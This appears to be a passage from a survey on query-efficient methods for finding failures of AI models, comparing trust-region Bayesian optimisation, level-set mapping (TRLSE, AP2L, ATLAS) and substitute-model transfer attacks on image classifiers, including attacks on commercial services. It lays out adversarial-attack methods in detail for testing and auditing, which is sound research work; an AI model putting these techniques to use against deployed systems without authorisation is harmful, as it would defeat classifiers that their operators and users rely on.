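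TuRBO outperformed the other methods on most problems in the main experiments, which allowed 1,500 to 20,000 queries. On the robot-control problem, it reached an average reward of about 9.4 after 2,000 queries, while an earlier method had a published median of 8.3 after 30,000. TuRBO also did well in a smaller test with 500 queries, but the functions in that test had only 6 or 10 inputs.

Restarts are useful for testing AI systems because they can lead to different failures. When Eriksson and colleagues restarted the search 50 times on the rover problem, it ended in widely separated places. Within each region, however, only a new highest score counts as a success, so the box moves towards one severe failure and nothing makes it spread across the others. Methods for mapping the whole failure set, such as Gibson and colleagues' ATLAS-AL, need different rules.

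### What TuRBO leaves unsolved

TuRBO's surrogates do not share data, and a restart discards everything learned in the old region. This is wasteful when each query takes a lot of time or money. The surrogates can also become slow. Ong (2026), in a paper on sharing data between local Gaussian processes, notes that a region where the search keeps improving can collect thousands of results before it restarts, which makes its surrogate as slow as a global one.

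Ong's alternative keeps every result, even when a box is dropped, because the boxes only determine where candidates come from. It divides the data into groups of up to about 200 or 400 neighbouring points, fits a Gaussian process to each group, and combines their predictions, giving more weight to those with lower variance. If two surrogates with otherwise equal weights predict 0.2 (standard deviation 0.1) and 0.8 (standard deviation 0.3), the combined prediction is 0.26. Each surrogate is fitted to only part of the data, so its variance tends to be too large, and the method shrinks it to compensate.

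Ong compared the method with TuRBO on 16 artificial functions with 10 to 100 inputs, running each search 10 times. The method clearly saved computing time on larger problems. On the Levy function with 100 inputs, it took 12 seconds on average to choose a batch, compared with 200 for TuRBO. TuRBO was faster on most of the functions with 10 or 20 inputs. Ong reports an overall saving of 34.9%, which matches the difference in median times across the 16 functions. The mean times differ by 87%, because TuRBO was very slow on a few functions.

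The evidence for better search is weaker. Ong reports a 2.6% reduction in the remaining distance to the optimum, but this is a percentage of a logarithm, so it changes with the units of the score. The version that produced this figure uses a confidence-bound rule and beat TuRBO on 12 of the 16 functions. When Ong pooled the functions by number of inputs, none of the differences from TuRBO was statistically significant. The version that used Thompson sampling, as TuRBO does, did slightly worse than TuRBO on average, so the benefit may come more from the acquisition rule than from keeping and sharing the data.

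On the robot-control problem, one version did clearly beat TuRBO. On the rover problem, no version was significantly better.

### Searching fewer dimensions

Another approach is to search over fewer values. *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack* (Ru and colleagues, 2020) and *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla and colleagues, 2019), two early attacks on image classifiers, search for a small, coarse pattern of changes and enlarge it to the size of the image. For example, an 8-by-8 grid stretched over a 32-by-32 colour image has 192 values to choose instead of 3,072, and each value changes a block of 16 pixels in one colour channel.

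This search works only if some coarse pattern within the permitted limit fools the classifier. More queries will not help it find failures that need finer detail. A trust region does not have this restriction, because the box can eventually move anywhere in the full space.

Experiments on other problems show both sides of this trade-off. Eriksson and colleagues tested a method that searches 20 dimensions on an artificial function with 200 inputs, all of which affected the output. The method did well at first, but TuRBO eventually overtook it. Hvarfner and colleagues used functions in which only four or six inputs had any effect, and a method built to find a few important inputs did best on average.

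### Following the slope

A local search can also estimate which way the score rises and move in that direction. Suwandi and Yin (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *GRAPE*. A Gaussian process surrogate fitted to scores also gives a normal distribution for the slope of the score at any point, so their method can estimate the slope without access to the classifier's internals.

GRAPE alternates between two stages. In the first, it makes five queries to learn about the slope at the current input x. It chooses each query z to maximise

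|∇ₓkₙ(x, z)|² / (kₙ(z, z) + σₙ²)

Here kₙ is the surrogate's covariance after n queries, ∇ₓ is the rate of change as x moves, and σₙ² is the variance of the noise. The numerator is large when the score at z would provide a lot of information about the slope at x. The denominator is the total uncertainty in the result at z. The formula equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the slope, which does not depend on what the query returns.

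In the second stage, GRAPE takes up to 30 steps, querying the target and updating the surrogate after each. Suppose the surrogate predicts that the score will rise by μ per unit of distance in some direction, with a standard deviation of σ. An earlier method called MPD picks the direction most likely to increase the score. It cannot distinguish μ = 2 and σ = 1 from μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, because both have a 97.7% chance of a rise. GRAPE instead ranks directions by the average rise in the cases where the score does rise:

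μ + σ pdf(μ/σ) / cdf(μ/σ)

This gives 2.05 for the first direction and 0.21 for the second. But the formula doesn't account for how likely the score is to rise. A third direction with μ = −1 and σ = 5 would get 3.65, so GRAPE would prefer it to the first, even though it has only a 42% chance of increasing the score. Multiplying each value by the chance of an increase would reverse the order, giving 1.53 for the third direction and 2.01 for the first.

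Suwandi and Yin attacked classifiers trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. GRAPE searched over one value per pixel, which gave 784 values for MNIST and 1,024 for CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 pixel has three colour values, so the search apparently changed all three together. Every query returned the classifier's raw scores for all labels. Each attack was limited to 2,000 queries on MNIST and 4,000 on CIFAR-10, and they counted a failed attack as using the full budget.

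The table gives the average number of queries over 10 runs. NEST-BO, another local method, estimates both the slope and how it changes.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1,971 | 3,222 |
| Global surrogate, expected improvement | 1,589 | 2,563 |
| Global surrogate, length scales adjusted for dimension | 1,381 | 2,114 |
| TuRBO | 1,143 | 1,239 |
| MPD | 827 | 1,338 |
| NEST-BO | 719 | 1,123 |
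| GRAPE | 216 | 341 |

GRAPE's figure for MNIST is striking because measuring the slope separately for each of the 784 pixels would take 785 queries. GRAPE never determines the whole slope, but a partly correct direction is evidently enough.

The size of GRAPE's lead is harder to interpret because its steps were ten times as long as MPD's. On MNIST, where each pixel could change by up to 0.3, a GRAPE step spread evenly over the image changes each pixel by 0.06. Five such steps reach the limit, while MPD needs 50. When Suwandi and Yin replaced GRAPE's first stage with random queries, the average rose only to 371, and they credit the ranking formula with most of the improvement over MPD. If MPD kept its shorter steps in that comparison, as the description suggests, some of the improvement came from GRAPE's longer steps.

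The attacks were also fairly easy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the permitted change of 0.2 on CIFAR-10 is more than six times the common limit of 8/255. Random search used less than the full budget on average, so it must sometimes have succeeded. Suwandi and Yin report a standard deviation of 498 for random search on MNIST, which cannot be right as described. With a mean of 1,971 and a cap of 2,000, the standard deviation could not exceed about 250.

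TuRBO's default settings may also have hurt its performance. With 784 inputs, the box halves only after 784 failures in a row, so an average attack on MNIST would have ended after at most one halving.

### Can a global surrogate compete?

Hvarfner and colleagues agree that the usual global surrogate fails in many dimensions, but they attribute the failure to its assumed length scales. The distance between random points in a unit cube grows with √d, so they make the expected length scale grow with √d too. The most likely value under their prior is about 0.2√d, which is 2.05 for 100 inputs. At that value, the typical correlation between two random points is 0.14 in any number of dimensions, whereas a length scale of 1 would make it 0.0002 for 100 inputs.

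A trust region has much the same effect, but by shrinking distances instead. With 100 inputs and a length scale of 1, a box with sides of 0.49 also gives a typical correlation of 0.14. Hvarfner and colleagues assume the score changes slowly across the whole space, while TuRBO needs this to hold only inside the box.

They also challenge the claim that a global search wastes its queries on distant, uncertain corners. Suppose that the tested inputs are practically independent, and that the best score is above the prior mean. They prove that expected improvement will then choose a query whose correlation ρ with the best input satisfies

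ρ √((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)) ≥ (best score − prior mean) / s

where s is the surrogate's prior standard deviation. If the best score is one standard deviation above the mean, ρ must be at least 0.54. If it is two above, ρ must be at least 0.75, which under a squared-exponential kernel puts the next query within 0.76 length scales of the best input. A poorly informed surrogate therefore makes expected improvement stay too close to home.

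This contradicts the results of Eriksson and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Their global searches used Thompson sampling on a fixed number of points spread over the whole space. In 200 dimensions, hardly any of those points would be near the best input, so the search could not stay close to it even if the surrogate favoured nearby points.

The rescaled global surrogate matched or beat TuRBO on four control problems with 12 to 32 inputs. On five larger problems, with 124 to 6,392 inputs, it came first on three and second on two. Hvarfner and colleagues still expect local models to do better when the score behaves differently in different regions, which was one of the original arguments for TuRBO.

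Later evidence mostly supports them. *BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented the main methods and ran each 20 times on six problems with 60 to 6,392 inputs, mostly for 1,000 rounds. Adding trust regions to the rescaled global method did not improve it on any problem, while giving TuRBO the rescaled length scales generally improved it. Changing only some inputs at a time mattered for TuRBO but made no difference to the global method, which can adjust its candidates by following the slope of its acquisition rule.

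Results on six problems may not carry over to others. Doumont and colleagues also tested three artificial functions, and a different method performed best on each, by a wide margin. None of these problems involved searching for failures of an AI model.

The image attacks of Suwandi and Yin are closer to that task, and local methods did better on them. TuRBO needed 17% fewer queries than the rescaled global surrogate on MNIST and 41% fewer on CIFAR-10. However, Doumont and colleagues found that other researchers' re-implementations of the global method can perform noticeably worse than the original, so this comparison needs to be repeated independently. Ong's poor results for global surrogates are also inconclusive, because those surrogates lacked the rescaled length scales.

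A tester can compare a global surrogate that has rescaled length scales with a local surrogate on a particular target without extra queries. Both predict the score of each new input before the tester runs it. If the local surrogate predicts better, as it did on the robot-control problem, a trust region is worth the added complexity. Otherwise, the global surrogate is simpler because it has no trust region to resize or restart.

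## Mapping the whole set of failing inputs

A search for the highest score can find the worst failure and still leave almost all of the failure set untested. Suppose the failing inputs form a ball, with the highest score at its centre and the threshold at its surface. An optimiser closes in on the centre, but the region within half a radius of the centre contains only a quarter of the failing inputs in two dimensions, 0.1% in ten, and less than one part in 10³⁰ in a hundred. The optimiser may also never visit a second ball of failures if its peak score is slightly lower.

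*Level-set estimation* classifies every allowed input by whether its score is above or below the threshold, so a query is useful if it could change one of those classifications. Another test deep inside a region where the surrogate already predicts failure might raise the best score found, but it would add almost nothing to the map. Reliability engineers call the same task contour finding, and *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) applies it to a NASA spacesuit under impact.

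Researchers judge the finished map by using it to classify a large set of test inputs. *Recall* is the share of true failures that the map labels as failures, and *precision* is the share of predicted failures that are real. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. If 5% of inputs fail, a useless map that labels every input a failure still has 100% recall, 5% precision and an F1 of 0.095.

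### TRLSE: trust regions that follow the threshold

TuRBO's trust regions need new rules to trace where the score crosses a threshold. A new best score no longer counts as a success, the best input is no longer the natural centre of a region, and the search must also classify inputs outside every region. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) provides such rules in a method called TRLSE.

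TRLSE runs many regions at once, each with its own surrogate. In every round, each region moves its centre to the point inside it whose predicted score is closest to the threshold. The region is then resized according to where the threshold falls in the surrogate's range of plausible scores. Its volume grows by 76% if the threshold is in the middle of that range and shrinks by 72% if it is at the very end. In 100 dimensions, even the 72% reduction shortens each side by little more than 1%, so resizing serves mainly to decide which regions to drop.

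TRLSE drops a region when its volume falls below half the starting value. It starts a replacement at the point outside the existing regions where the straddle rule, applied to a global surrogate, gives the highest value. It picks the next query inside the regions by applying the same rule to the local surrogates. In the final map, local surrogates classify the inputs inside regions and the global surrogate classifies the rest.

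Ngo and colleagues prove that an input outside the regions is, with a chosen probability, either classified correctly or within a small margin of the threshold. This margin shrinks as the search starts more regions. The proof assumes that the scores are a random draw from a Gaussian process. They tested TRLSE on eight problems with 10 to 1,000 dimensions, and it had the best average F1 on six. The set to be mapped filled at least 20% of the space in seven of the problems and 3.3% in the eighth, where the plain straddle rule did better than TRLSE.

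### AP2L: a bound on the map's errors

Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, want a guarantee that holds for any surrogate. They simulate a drone that tries to overtake another on the way to a gate, and map the starting positions from which it succeeds. Their method, AP2L, gives each untested position a selection score, which is highest where the surrogate predicts the edge of this set.

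AP2L uses a separate calibration set of about 100 random starts with known outcomes to measure how much the selection score underestimates the surrogate's mistakes. It raises the score to correct for this, queries the start with the highest corrected score, and refits the surrogate. It stops when every remaining corrected score is below a limit. Deglurkar and colleagues prove that, with about 90% confidence, the map's error rate is then below a stated bound.

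The bound was about 10% when two of the drones' 12 position and velocity values varied, 17% with three and 21% with four. Tolerances fixed in advance account for 8, 15 and 20 of those percentage points. A bound of this size is little help when failures are rare, because if 5% of inputs fail, a map that predicts no failures has an error rate of only 5%.

### How ATLAS works

TRLSE and AP2L both concentrate their queries near the threshold. Gibson and colleagues also want examples from inside the failure set, but they point out that a search can locate the inside only from the surrogate's predictions, which are often wrong. Their method, ATLAS, corrects these predictions instead of the query-selection score that AP2L corrects, so every rule that uses the predictions benefits.

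1. *Set aside a calibration set.* Query the target on random inputs from the whole space, 112 of them in the main tests, and keep the results out of the main surrogate.
2. *Fit a global surrogate* to all the other queries so far.
3. *Correct it.* Compare the surrogate's predictions with the true scores on the calibration set, fit a second model to the errors, and subtract the predicted error everywhere. If the surrogate predicts 0.3 for an input and the second model estimates that this is 0.5 too high, the corrected prediction is −0.2, and the input moves from the failing side of the threshold to the safe side.
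4. *Place the regions.* Choose two centres for *boundary regions*, near the predicted threshold, and two for *saturation regions*, where the surrogate predicts failures. A distance term favours centres that lie apart.
5. *Query inside each region*, using a local surrogate.
6. *Add the results and start again from step 2*, with new centres.

With the threshold at zero, the rules for placing centres are:

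boundary: cβσ − |μ|

saturation: βσ + βσP(1 − P) + wP

Here μ and σ are the corrected prediction and its uncertainty, and P is the predicted probability of failure. Gibson and colleagues set β to 1.96 and usually set c to 2, so the boundary rule is the straddle rule with double weight on uncertainty. The weight w controls how strongly the saturation rule favors likely failures.

The three candidates used earlier to compare acquisition rules show how much w matters.

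| Candidate | Boundary | Saturation, w = 1 | Saturation, w = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: predicted 0.6, uncertainty 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.39 | 40.3 |
| B: predicted 0.0, uncertainty 0.5 | 1.96 | 1.73 | 21.2 |
| C: predicted −0.3, uncertainty 1.0 | 3.62 | 2.80 | 17.7 |

At w = 40, the saturation rule picks A, the near-certain failure. At w = 1, it picks C, which is probably safe, so it explores instead of collecting failures. The right weight depends on the units of the score, so Gibson and colleagues used values from 40 to 5 million on their test functions.

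The distance term for a candidate at distance r from a centre already chosen in that round is

10 / (1 + exp(−(r − η) / 10η))

where η is the preferred separation. It equals 4.75 on top of the old centre, 5.0 at the preferred separation and at most 10 far away. This can separate centres when scores vary by a few units. On the largest test function, however, the uncertainty term alone was at least about 36,000, so the distance term could hardly affect the choice.

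ATLAS scores inputs in a boundary region by combining closeness to the threshold with uncertainty, and ranks inputs in a saturation region by βσ + wP. The local surrogates also need correcting, but a new calibration set for every region would soon use up the budget. To correct them, ATLAS leaves out each local training point in turn, predicts its score from the others, and uses the errors.

ATLAS's regions keep a fixed size and last for one round, unlike TuRBO's and TRLSE's. At the end, the tester has a collection of the failures found and a corrected surrogate that can classify any input.

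### Results on artificial functions

Gibson and colleagues compared the three methods on Ackley, Rastrigin and Rosenbrock, standard test functions for optimisers, with 10, 50 and 100 input variables. They flipped the functions so that higher was worse and set each threshold so that 5% of the space failed. Each method ran 30 times with 650 queries. They counted ATLAS's 112 calibration queries against that budget but gave AP2L 112 extra. The test set held 50,000 failing inputs and 950,000 others.

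| Function | Inputs | F1: AP2L | F1: TRLSE | F1: ATLAS | Recall: TRLSE | Recall: ATLAS | Precision: TRLSE | Precision: ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 10 | 0.088 | 0.681 | 0.664 | 59% | 64% | 80% | 70% |
| Ackley | 50 | 0.010 | 0.391 | 0.454 | 27% | 62% | 69% | 36% |
| Ackley | 100 | 0.002 | 0.182 | 0.307 | 10% | 21% | 79% | 61% |
| Rastrigin | 10 | 0.259 | 0.366 | 0.432 | 26% | 51% | 63% | 39% |
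| Rastrigin | 50 | 0.245 | 0.396 | 0.471 | 27% | 39% | 74% | 61% |
| Rastrigin | 100 | 0.227 | 0 | 0.273 | 0% | 19% | none predicted | 53% |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 0.019 | 0.682 | 0.700 | 58% | 79% | 84% | 63% |
| Rosenbrock | 50 | 0.006 | 0.185 | 0.300 | 11% | 19% | 75% | 78% |
| Rosenbrock | 100 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.461 | 0% | 41% | none predicted | 55% |

ATLAS had the highest recall in all nine settings and the highest F1 in eight, but its precision was lower than TRLSE's in six of the seven settings where TRLSE predicted any failures. On Ackley with 50 inputs, ATLAS found more than twice the share of failures that TRLSE did, but almost two-thirds of the failures ATLAS predicted were false alarms. That may be worthwhile for a tester who can check a predicted failure with a single query. With 100 inputs, ATLAS still missed between 59% and 81% of the failing test inputs.

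In six of the nine settings, AP2L did worse than labelling every input a failure. Deglurkar and colleagues had tested it on at most four dimensions.

TRLSE's two zeros are odd, since Ngo and colleagues reported useful maps with up to 1,000 inputs. Its search worked on Rosenbrock with 100 inputs, where 66% of its queries hit failures, compared with 48% of ATLAS's queries after calibration, but its map still labelled every test input safe. The comparison may understate what TRLSE can do, because Gibson and colleagues gave it only four regions, to match ATLAS. Ngo and colleagues used 40 to 200 regions on problems with ten or more inputs and found that too few can hurt accuracy.

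Gibson and colleagues also report that ATLAS found the most failures per query in eight of nine settings, but this rate excludes ATLAS's calibration queries. Over all 650 queries, ATLAS found clearly more failures than TRLSE in five settings and clearly fewer in three, and the two nearly tied in the other.

#### What calibration contributes

Gibson and colleagues also ran ATLAS without its calibration set. With 100 inputs, F1 was 0.163 on Ackley, 0.003 on Rastrigin and 0.100 on Rosenbrock. Moving 50 of the 650 queries into calibration raised these figures to 0.322, 0.288 and 0.457. With 10 inputs, calibration made much less difference, and on Rosenbrock it lowered F1 slightly, from 0.732 to 0.701. Too much calibration also lowered F1, which was only 0.029 on the 100-input Ackley function with 375 calibration queries.

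These results show that some random queries are essential when the input has many dimensions, but they don't establish that a second model is the best way to use them. As Gibson and colleagues describe the algorithm, the main surrogate starts with no data and is never trained on the calibration set. Without calibration, it learns only from inputs that it selected itself. Adding the same 50 random points to its training data might have helped just as much, but the experiments did not include that version.

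They chose the calibration share after this sweep, which used the same functions as the main comparison. The sweep did not include 112 queries, but the results at 50 and 100 were similar, so this choice probably gave ATLAS little advantage. The choice of w matters more, because on Rastrigin with 50 inputs they kept w at 40 after seeing that a larger value reduced F1. A tester with a real target would not know the true set of failing inputs, which is needed to calculate F1.

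To test this, they repeated the comparison with w = 40 and c = 2 throughout. ATLAS still had the best recall in eight settings and the best F1 in seven. But its F1 on Rastrigin with 100 inputs dropped from 0.273 to 0.066, below the 0.095 from labelling every input a failure. On Rosenbrock with 50 inputs, F1 rose from 0.300 to 0.498 even though the share of queries that hit failures fell from 60% to 17%, so the weight that collects the most failures can produce a worse map.

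#### Boundary and saturation regions

Gibson and colleagues also ran ATLAS with only one kind of region. The table shows F1 and the share of the 538 post-calibration queries that hit failures, all with 100 inputs.

| Regions | Ackley: F1 | Ackley: hits | Rastrigin: F1 | Rastrigin: hits | Rosenbrock: F1 | Rosenbrock: hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary only | 0.223 | 48% | 0.255 | 1.5% | 0.503 | 22% |
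| Saturation only | 0.311 | 86% | 0.011 | 91% | 0.015 | 91% |
| Both | 0.307 | 52% | 0.273 | 50% | 0.461 | 48% |

Saturation regions were far better at finding failures, but on two of the three functions the resulting map was almost useless. Boundary regions gave the best map on Rosenbrock but found about eight failures in 538 queries on Rastrigin. The mixture's F1 was always close to the best, so it is a sensible default for a tester who knows nothing about the target.

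ATLAS's collection of failures is less representative than Gibson and colleagues suggest. On Rosenbrock with 100 inputs, 33% of the failures it found scored higher than all 50,000 failing inputs in the test set, as did 20% on Ackley, which they count as extra coverage. In the ball example, however, 99.997% of the failing inputs in 100 dimensions lie in the outer tenth of the radius, where the score is nearest the threshold, so a representative sample would consist almost entirely of mild failures. An auditor may have good reason to oversample severe failures, but their share of the collection then doesn't reflect their share of the failure set.

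The failures in these tests were also not rare. At a failure rate of 5%, random sampling finds about 33 failures in 650 queries.

### Results on image classifiers

For images, ATLAS searches the *latent space* of a generator, a neural network that turns a list of numbers (32 for MNIST and CIFAR-10) and a class label into a picture. The search keeps the label fixed and changes the numbers to find pictures that the classifier gets wrong, such as a stingray classified as a great white shark. Each picture's score is the classifier's raw score for the chosen wrong class minus its highest raw score for any other class. A result of zero or more counts as a classifier failure.

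This set-up needs no limit on pixel changes, but it relies on the generator to produce images that match their labels. Gibson and colleagues do not describe having people check that each failing image still showed its original class. Some of the failures may therefore be due to badly generated images rather than classifier mistakes.

The five targets were one MNIST classifier, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, one classifier was standard and the other was trained to resist adversarial inputs. Each method had 650 queries per pair of classes, with 20 pairs per target. NES estimates the slope of the score from small random changes to the input, then follows that slope. SignHunter searches for the best direction, up or down, to move each number in the input. The BayesOpt attack of Ru and colleagues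 stopped at the first failing input it found.

Three measures describe how the failures are distributed:

- *Spread* is the average distance between two failures in the collection.
- *Spacing* is the average distance from a failure to its nearest neighbour, divided by Spread. It is near 0 when failures form tight clusters and near 1 when they are evenly scattered.
- *Margin J* measures the variety of scores. Sort the failures into 20 equal bins by how far they exceed the threshold, and let pₖ be the share in bin k. Then J = −(Σ pₖ ln pₖ) / ln 20. It is 0 if all failures fall in one bin, 0.23 if they divide evenly between two, and 1 if they fill all 20 evenly.

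The table averages the published figures over the five targets. It gives Spread relative to uniform random sampling because distances in the ImageNet generator's latent space are larger.

| Method | Class pairs with a failure | Queries to first failure | Failures found | Margin J | Relative Spread | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 95% | 168 | 130 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| NES | 82% | 128 | 185 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
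| SignHunter | 96% | 95 | 240 | 0.69 | 1.06 | 0.27 |
| BayesOpt | 97% | 74 | stops at 1 | – | – | – |
| Uniform sampling | 57% | 148 | 10 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The figures for the first failure cover only the pairs where a method succeeded, which makes uniform sampling and NES look better than they are. BayesOpt and SignHunter succeeded about as often as ATLAS and reached a first failure much sooner on average, so either is a better choice for a tester who needs only one counterexample.

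NES and SignHunter also found more failures than ATLAS on all five targets, so the case for ATLAS depends on how much its failures differ from one another. There is good evidence that they differ more than SignHunter's. SignHunter has a Spacing of 0.27, against 0.61 for ATLAS, and a high Spread. These figures suggest that its failures form tight clusters far apart, probably because it pushes each number to one end of its range. A larger collection also has closer neighbours, but that can't explain the gap in Spacing, because in 32 dimensions, doubling the number of evenly scattered points shortens the nearest distance by only about 2%.

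The failures NES found were spaced almost as evenly as those ATLAS found, but they covered a smaller part of the latent space. Gibson and colleagues ran NES and SignHunter for the full budget but do not say whether either restarted from a new point after succeeding. Restarting is an obvious way to get more varied failures from an optimiser, so the comparison would unfairly favour ATLAS if neither did.

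Margin J is weaker evidence. ATLAS had the highest value on four of the five targets, but led the next-best method by only 0.01 to 0.04. The standard deviations between class pairs were 0.08 to 0.27, and the paper reports no test of whether the leads could be due to chance. J also penalises small collections of failures. Five failures can fill at most five bins, which limits J to 0.54. Uniform sampling averaged 5.2 failures on the standard CIFAR-10 classifier and scored 0.49. Calculating J also requires the highest possible score, which nobody knows for a classifier, and Gibson and colleagues do not explain what they used instead.

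The ATLAS experiments do not include a BayesOpt attack that keeps searching after its first failure, because BayesOpt was too slow. Two ImageNet runs of the ordinary version, which stops at the first failure, reached a 12-hour limit after about 490 and 585 queries without finding one. The slowest ATLAS run took 37 minutes, and no run of NES or SignHunter took more than two minutes.

The image tests show that ATLAS can work when failures are much rarer than 5%. On MNIST, uniform sampling found an average of 1.2 failures in 650 queries, a rate of about 0.2%, while ATLAS found 174. At a 0.2% failure rate, a calibration set of 112 random images would usually contain no failures. The correction can still work because the graded score measures how far each safe image is from failing.

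Gibson and colleagues use the collections to suggest what each classifier responds to. Every stingray that one ImageNet classifier mistook for a great white shark appeared in open water, so they infer that the classifier relies on the ocean more than on the shark's body. But stingrays usually appear in water, so they would need to show that the stingrays the classifier did not mistake for sharks had less open water around them.

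The image results do not include recall or precision, which is their largest gap. Spread, Spacing and Margin J describe only the failures that a method found, so a collection could do well on all three and still miss most of the failure set. The evidence that ATLAS can map a failure set comes entirely from the three artificial functions. Gibson and colleagues did not test a language model. To do so, the method would first need a numerical space in which every point corresponds to a usable sentence.

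## Cheaper stand-ins for the target

Most of the searches described so far use only information from querying the target. A tester can often get some of the same information from a system that is easier or faster to use. For an image classifier, this can be a second classifier that the tester can inspect and run freely, and for a self-driving car, a simplified simulation that takes seconds instead of minutes.

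### Copying the target and attacking the copy

With such a substitute model, the tester can calculate how the score changes with every pixel. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed how to train a substitute from the target's answers alone, even if they are only labels.

1. *Collect a few typical inputs.* They used 150 digits from the MNIST test images in one experiment, and 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad in another.
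2. *Query the target* for a label for each image.
3. *Train the copy* on those labels.
4. *Double the set.* For each image, make a new one by moving every pixel up or down by 0.1, in the direction that raises the copy's output for the label the target gave.
5. *Repeat* from step 2.

Doubling a set of 100 images six times produces 6,400 images, and each needs one query to the target. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying the target with random noise, but copies trained on those answers did not learn the task.

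They then altered 10,000 test images by moving every pixel by ε = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that most increased the copy's error. The target, a classifier hosted by MetaMind, had labelled about 95% of ordinary images correctly. It mislabelled 84.24% of the images made with the first copy and 78.72% of those made with the second. The copies were only 81% and 67% accurate, but they were good enough to show which changes would affect the target.

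Once the copy is trained, the tester can attack any number of images with one query each, so this approach suits a tester who wants thousands of failures more than one who wants a single counterexample. Papernot and colleagues also reduced the number of training queries by expanding only 400 random images per round after the third. Attacks using a copy made this way with 2,000 queries succeeded 97.72% of the time against a classifier trained through a Google service, compared with 92.05% for an ordinary copy made with 6,400. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the attack to other kinds of copies and targets, including decision trees.

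In 2025, a team in an Amazon challenge likewise trained a simulator of a target's defences and used it to search offline.

### Why failures transfer, and when they don't

A failure *transfers* if an input that fools the copy also fools the target. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to the two models having similar boundaries and correlated slopes. When an input has many components, even a weak correlation is enough. Suppose that raising any one of 784 pixels by one unit changes the target's score by 0.01, upward for some pixels and downward for others. Moving every pixel by 0.3 in the right direction raises the score by 2.35. Moving each pixel by the same amount in a random direction typically changes the score by only 0.08, because the effects mostly cancel. If the copy gives the right direction for 60% of the pixels, the score rises by 0.47, more than five times the typical random change.

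The reason separately trained models have correlated slopes is less clear. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a suggestion by Ilyas and colleagues that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns, whatever their design. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) still describes the reasons as poorly understood and warns that transfer does not always occur.

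Training the target on altered images can prevent most of the copy's failures from transferring to it. When Papernot and colleagues trained a target on images altered by 0.3, only 1.31% of the copy's failures transferred, so a tester would need about 76 attempts per failure. Training on alterations of 0.15 was much less effective. Attacks of size 0.3 then succeeded 10.12% of the time when they used the target's own gradients, but 38.54% of the time when they used the copy's. Papernot and colleagues think such training hides the useful gradients near ordinary images without removing the failures, while the copy still has those gradients.

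Transfer is also less reliable when the tester wants a particular wrong label, because the altered image must cross the boundary for that label. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes such an attack on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service. Only 18% of the images transferred, even though the attackers used several substitutes together.

The copy's design also affects transfer, which ranged from 43% to 76% across the nine designs Papernot and colleagues tested, though they call the effect limited. The copy with the same design as the target did best. All these results come from small classifiers and large pixel changes, so the highest success rates are unlikely to carry over to harder targets.

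### Using a substitute as a prior

An attack that relies only on transfer does not learn from its failures. If the target labels the altered image correctly, the tester has no rule for correcting the substitute. Cheng and colleagues provide one by using the substitute's score f′(x) as the prior mean of a Gaussian process. In the notation used earlier, and with no noise, the prediction is

μ(x) = λf′(x) + kₓᵀK⁻¹(y − λy′)

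where y′ lists the substitute's scores on the tested inputs and λ is the weight given to the substitute. The surrogate therefore learns the difference between the two models.

Suppose λ = 1 and the kernel has a length scale of 1. At x = 0, the substitute predicts 0.8 but the target scores 0.3, so the substitute is 0.5 too high. If the substitute predicts 1.5 at x = 1, the corrected prediction is 1.5 − 0.61 × 0.5 = 1.2. At x = 3, the correction is less than 0.01, so the surrogate's prediction is almost the same as the substitute's.

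Using a substitute can harm the search if it matches the target poorly. Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on the search's total shortfall from the best possible score. The bound is proportional to ‖f − λf′‖, where f is the target function, f′ is the substitute and λ is the weight given to the substitute. This norm measures how large and uneven the difference between f and λf′ is under the kernel. Without a substitute, the norm is ‖f‖, so a poor substitute can make the bound larger than it would be with none.

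If f and f′ are equally large and have similarity ρ (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated), using the substitute at full weight multiplies the bound by √(2(1 − ρ)). This improves the bound only if ρ is above 0.5, and an unrelated substitute makes it 41% worse. The best weight is λ = ρ, which multiplies the bound by √(1 − ρ²) and so never makes it worse.

The tester does not know ρ, so Cheng and colleagues choose the weight λ that makes the observed scores most probable, just as they choose the kernel's parameters. After five rounds, the fitted weight was about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet. If these weights were close to the true similarities, full weight would lower the bound by 37% on CIFAR-10, close to the 40% reduction at the best weight. On ImageNet, full weight would raise the bound by 10%, while the best weight would lower it by 8%.

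The results follow the same pattern. The table shows the share of images for which the attack succeeded within 1,000 queries, and then the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Target | No substitute | Full weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CIFAR-10) | 99.6%, 83 | 99.9%, 16 | 100%, 15 |
| DenseNet-121 (CIFAR-10) | 99.7%, 93 | 99.7%, 25 | 100%, 19 |
| SENet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 99.7%, 81 | 99.9%, 14 | 100%, 14 |
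| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 89.2%, 169 | 60.8%, 186 | 91.4%, 115 |
| MobileNet-v2 (ImageNet) | 97.8%, 133 | 78.7%, 136 | 98.7%, 95 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 77.5%, 219 | 43.9%, 223 | 83.6%, 189 |

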